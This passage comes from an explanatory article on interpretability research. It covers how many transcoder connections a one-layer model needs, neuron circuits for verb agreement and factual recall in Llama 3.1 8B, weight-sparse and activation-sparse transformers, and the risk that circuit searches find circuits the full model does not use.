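Measuring helpfulness for every weight would take too much computation, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. Nearly half had a positive average, although some of those averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. Preserving 90% of the weights' total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of them, or some 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% would require about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together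 could have a different effect.

So a complete account has to explain the connections as well as the features. At 20 seconds per weight, one person would need about 22 years of full-time work to read the 8 million connections in this single-layer model, and would then have to work out how they combine on each text. The account would still be incomplete, because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP layer perfectly. The team added the transcoder's error back in to match the original model but couldn't assign it to any connection. Several of the transcoder's features were also polysemantic.

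Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking the weights better would solve this, since so many of the weights are helpful. They think changing the units is more promising. For example, if tokens that end words tend to be followed by tokens that begin new ones, a single connection between the two groups could replace millions of connections between individual tokens. Using sines and cosines as units made most neurons in the modular addition model readable, but Turner and colleagues have not found units that do the same for their language model.

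## Can a few neurons explain a behaviour when most of the layer is unexplained?

Even a one-layer model has millions of useful connections, so a complete explanation of the model may be too long for anyone to read. A smaller goal is to explain one thing the model does, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. Researchers call the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, and the connections between them, a circuit. If the circuit contains few neurons, a person can study those neurons without explaining the rest of the layer.

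### Ranking neurons by their effect on one choice

Arora and colleagues looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each sentence, they measured how much higher the model scored the right form of the verb than the wrong one.

Ablating every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs. They instead estimated each neuron's contribution from its gradient, which is how much the score difference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. In one method, integrated gradients, a neuron's attribution is

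(a − a′) × (average gradient between a′ and a)

where a is its activation on the original sentence and a′ its activation on the other sentence in the pair. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its attribution is 0.4.

The gradient can vary between a′ and a, so the team measured it at ten points. A second method, RelP, needs only one measurement. It fixes the attention pattern, the scaling in layer normalization and the curved part of each neuron's gate at their values on the current text, which makes the rest of the model much simpler. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 3, the plain gradient attributes the full product of 6 to each.

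### Testing the circuit

The neurons with the highest attributions form a candidate circuit. Two measures put numbers on the ablation tests described earlier, which keep only the explained part or only the rest:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the average score difference. It is m_full for the intact model, m_circuit when only the circuit's neurons keep their activations, m_rest when only the other neurons do, and m_none when none do. Ablated neurons are fixed at their average activation.

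A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. Suppose the intact model scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, and ablating every neuron removes this difference. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6 points and the other neurons alone give 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, at most 0.04% of the model's total, both measures were nearly perfect.

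Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used the MLP layer's output coordinates instead of its neurons, and circuits of output coordinates need about 100 times as many units. Neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features with integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. This comparison is of circuit size, so it doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to describe as the features.

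The result also covers only the choice between two verb forms. A neuron that makes the model expect a verb, but acts identically on both sentences, has an attribution of zero. Even a short list of neurons can have many connections. When the team started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness just above 80%. At 20 seconds each, one person would need more than 550 hours to read them.

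### From Dallas to Austin

The team also studied how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially relevant.

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
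| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Not specified |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. They could change the model's top answer this way for every group except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

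They then varied the activation of one "Say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. In most cases, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model take the last step from state to capital. It is weaker evidence about the whole circuit, since 234 of the 257 neurons are not in any of the groups. They had also excluded 12 other neurons that are active on every kind of text, because these did not seem specific to the task.

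### One role on a prompt, several over all text

A neuron in a small, readable circuit can still be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to 150 independent features, each present on 0.1% of tokens. When one is present, the chance that any of the other 149 is also present is only about 14%. So on most prompts that activate the neuron, it has a single role, even though it has 150 over all text.

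Some neurons in the verb circuit are like this. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest attribution at the subject noun in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Its activation is negative on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations seem to come mostly from Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to", and their automatic description includes the Portuguese word "podem". The neuron doesn't play this second role in an English sentence about secretaries.

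General descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. When the model added two numbers between 0 and 99, neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributed almost only when the answer ended in 1, but the relevant activations are described as occurring on "and" before lists. Another neuron contributed mainly to answers ending in 7. Its description, which mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents, is closer, but few readers would guess from it that the neuron helps with addition.

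"Helps with answers ending in 1" is a useful description of a neuron for addition problems, but it would be a poor guide to what the same neuron does on text from a novel. To explain a whole layer this way, researchers would need to find circuits for everything the model does, then combine each neuron's roles across those circuits.

### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model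 less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it with every other component fixed at its average value. They required a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

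One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two MLP neurons and one attention head:

1. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
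4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

The circuit has only nine connections. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them play no part in this explanation.

Researchers tested their account of a circuit that closes nested lists. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is stronger evidence for the account than reproducing the examples used to find the circuit.

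Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, fewer nonzero weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but OpenAI's researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Some components also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation are still uninterpreted.

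To connect this work to ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to carry that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The team calls these results preliminary.

### Circuits that the search creates

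A small circuit may do a task in a way that the full model doesn't. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense ones. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 components to reach 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

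In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they used the second name instead of the first.

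Layer normalization may be part of the problem. Removing most components shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then magnifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient to produce the behaviour. When the researcher held the normalization at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. The researcher also set ablated components to zero, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than OpenAI's method of replacing them with their average values.

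The risk is greatest when a search selects components directly by their performance after ablation, because it can find combinations whose errors happen to cancel. RelP ranks neurons before any ablation, which should make this less likely, but testing a circuit on a different kind of sentence would still be a useful check.

### How many of the remaining weights make sense?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on all kinds of text instead of one task. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and separately removed it only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule could apply to at most half of all tokens. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to prevent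 at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply could prevent at most 25%.

| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 10% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12% | 0.4% |

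The percentages refer to nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable rule of this kind. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Training a model with few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues limited each MLP layer to eight active neurons instead of limiting the number of weights. In the description test reported earlier, their sparse TinyStories model scored 87% and an ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 67%, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity and not from the extra neurons. All 20 neurons the team examined by hand had a recognisable theme, such as loud noises or the moral of a story.

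The team then gave the model the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which it continues with "eat" with a probability of 98%. They looked for the neurons behind this prediction and found that eleven were enough. Those in the early layers respond to words such as "something" or to a character's hunger, and those in later layers promote verbs and "eat" itself. Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

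They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. Here, faithfulness is the share of the original probability that remains when only the circuit's neurons are active, and completeness is the share that remains without them. For some of the prompts, the table shows the smallest circuit that reached 95% faithfulness.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability remaining without the circuit |
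|---|---|---|
| "better" (after hot soup) | 10 | 4% |
| "eat" | 11 | 20% |
| "treasure" (on a pirate's map) | 12 | 61% |
| "mirror" (after brushing her hair) | 3 | 91% |
| "door" (after putting on shoes) | 49 | 2% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but they are hardly necessary, because other neurons can make the same prediction. An account of those three would be correct but leave out most of the neurons that support the word. The median circuit had 12 neurons, and one prompt had no adequate circuit with 50 or fewer.

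Small circuits are less surprising in this model than in Llama. Only 40 of this model's 40,960 neurons can be active at any one token, so there are few candidates for a circuit. The search also selected neurons by their effects under ablation, so it may have found combinations that the full model doesn't rely on.

Knowing the neurons also let the team test other methods. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of sum a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. They trained one with the right number of features and the right number active at once. Its closest matches to the neurons' output vectors averaged only 0.46, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input instead, reached 0.71. Even under favourable conditions, learned features can differ considerably from the units the model uses.

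The sparse model's neurons are readable, but it needs 8,192 of them per layer to predict text as well as an ordinary model with 1,024. Across the 35 models the team trained, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Widening the layers further also left more neurons dead, up to 23% in the widest and sparsest model. The team has tested this only on children's stories, and its models are too small to show whether neurons for abstract reasoning or factual knowledge would be equally easy to read.
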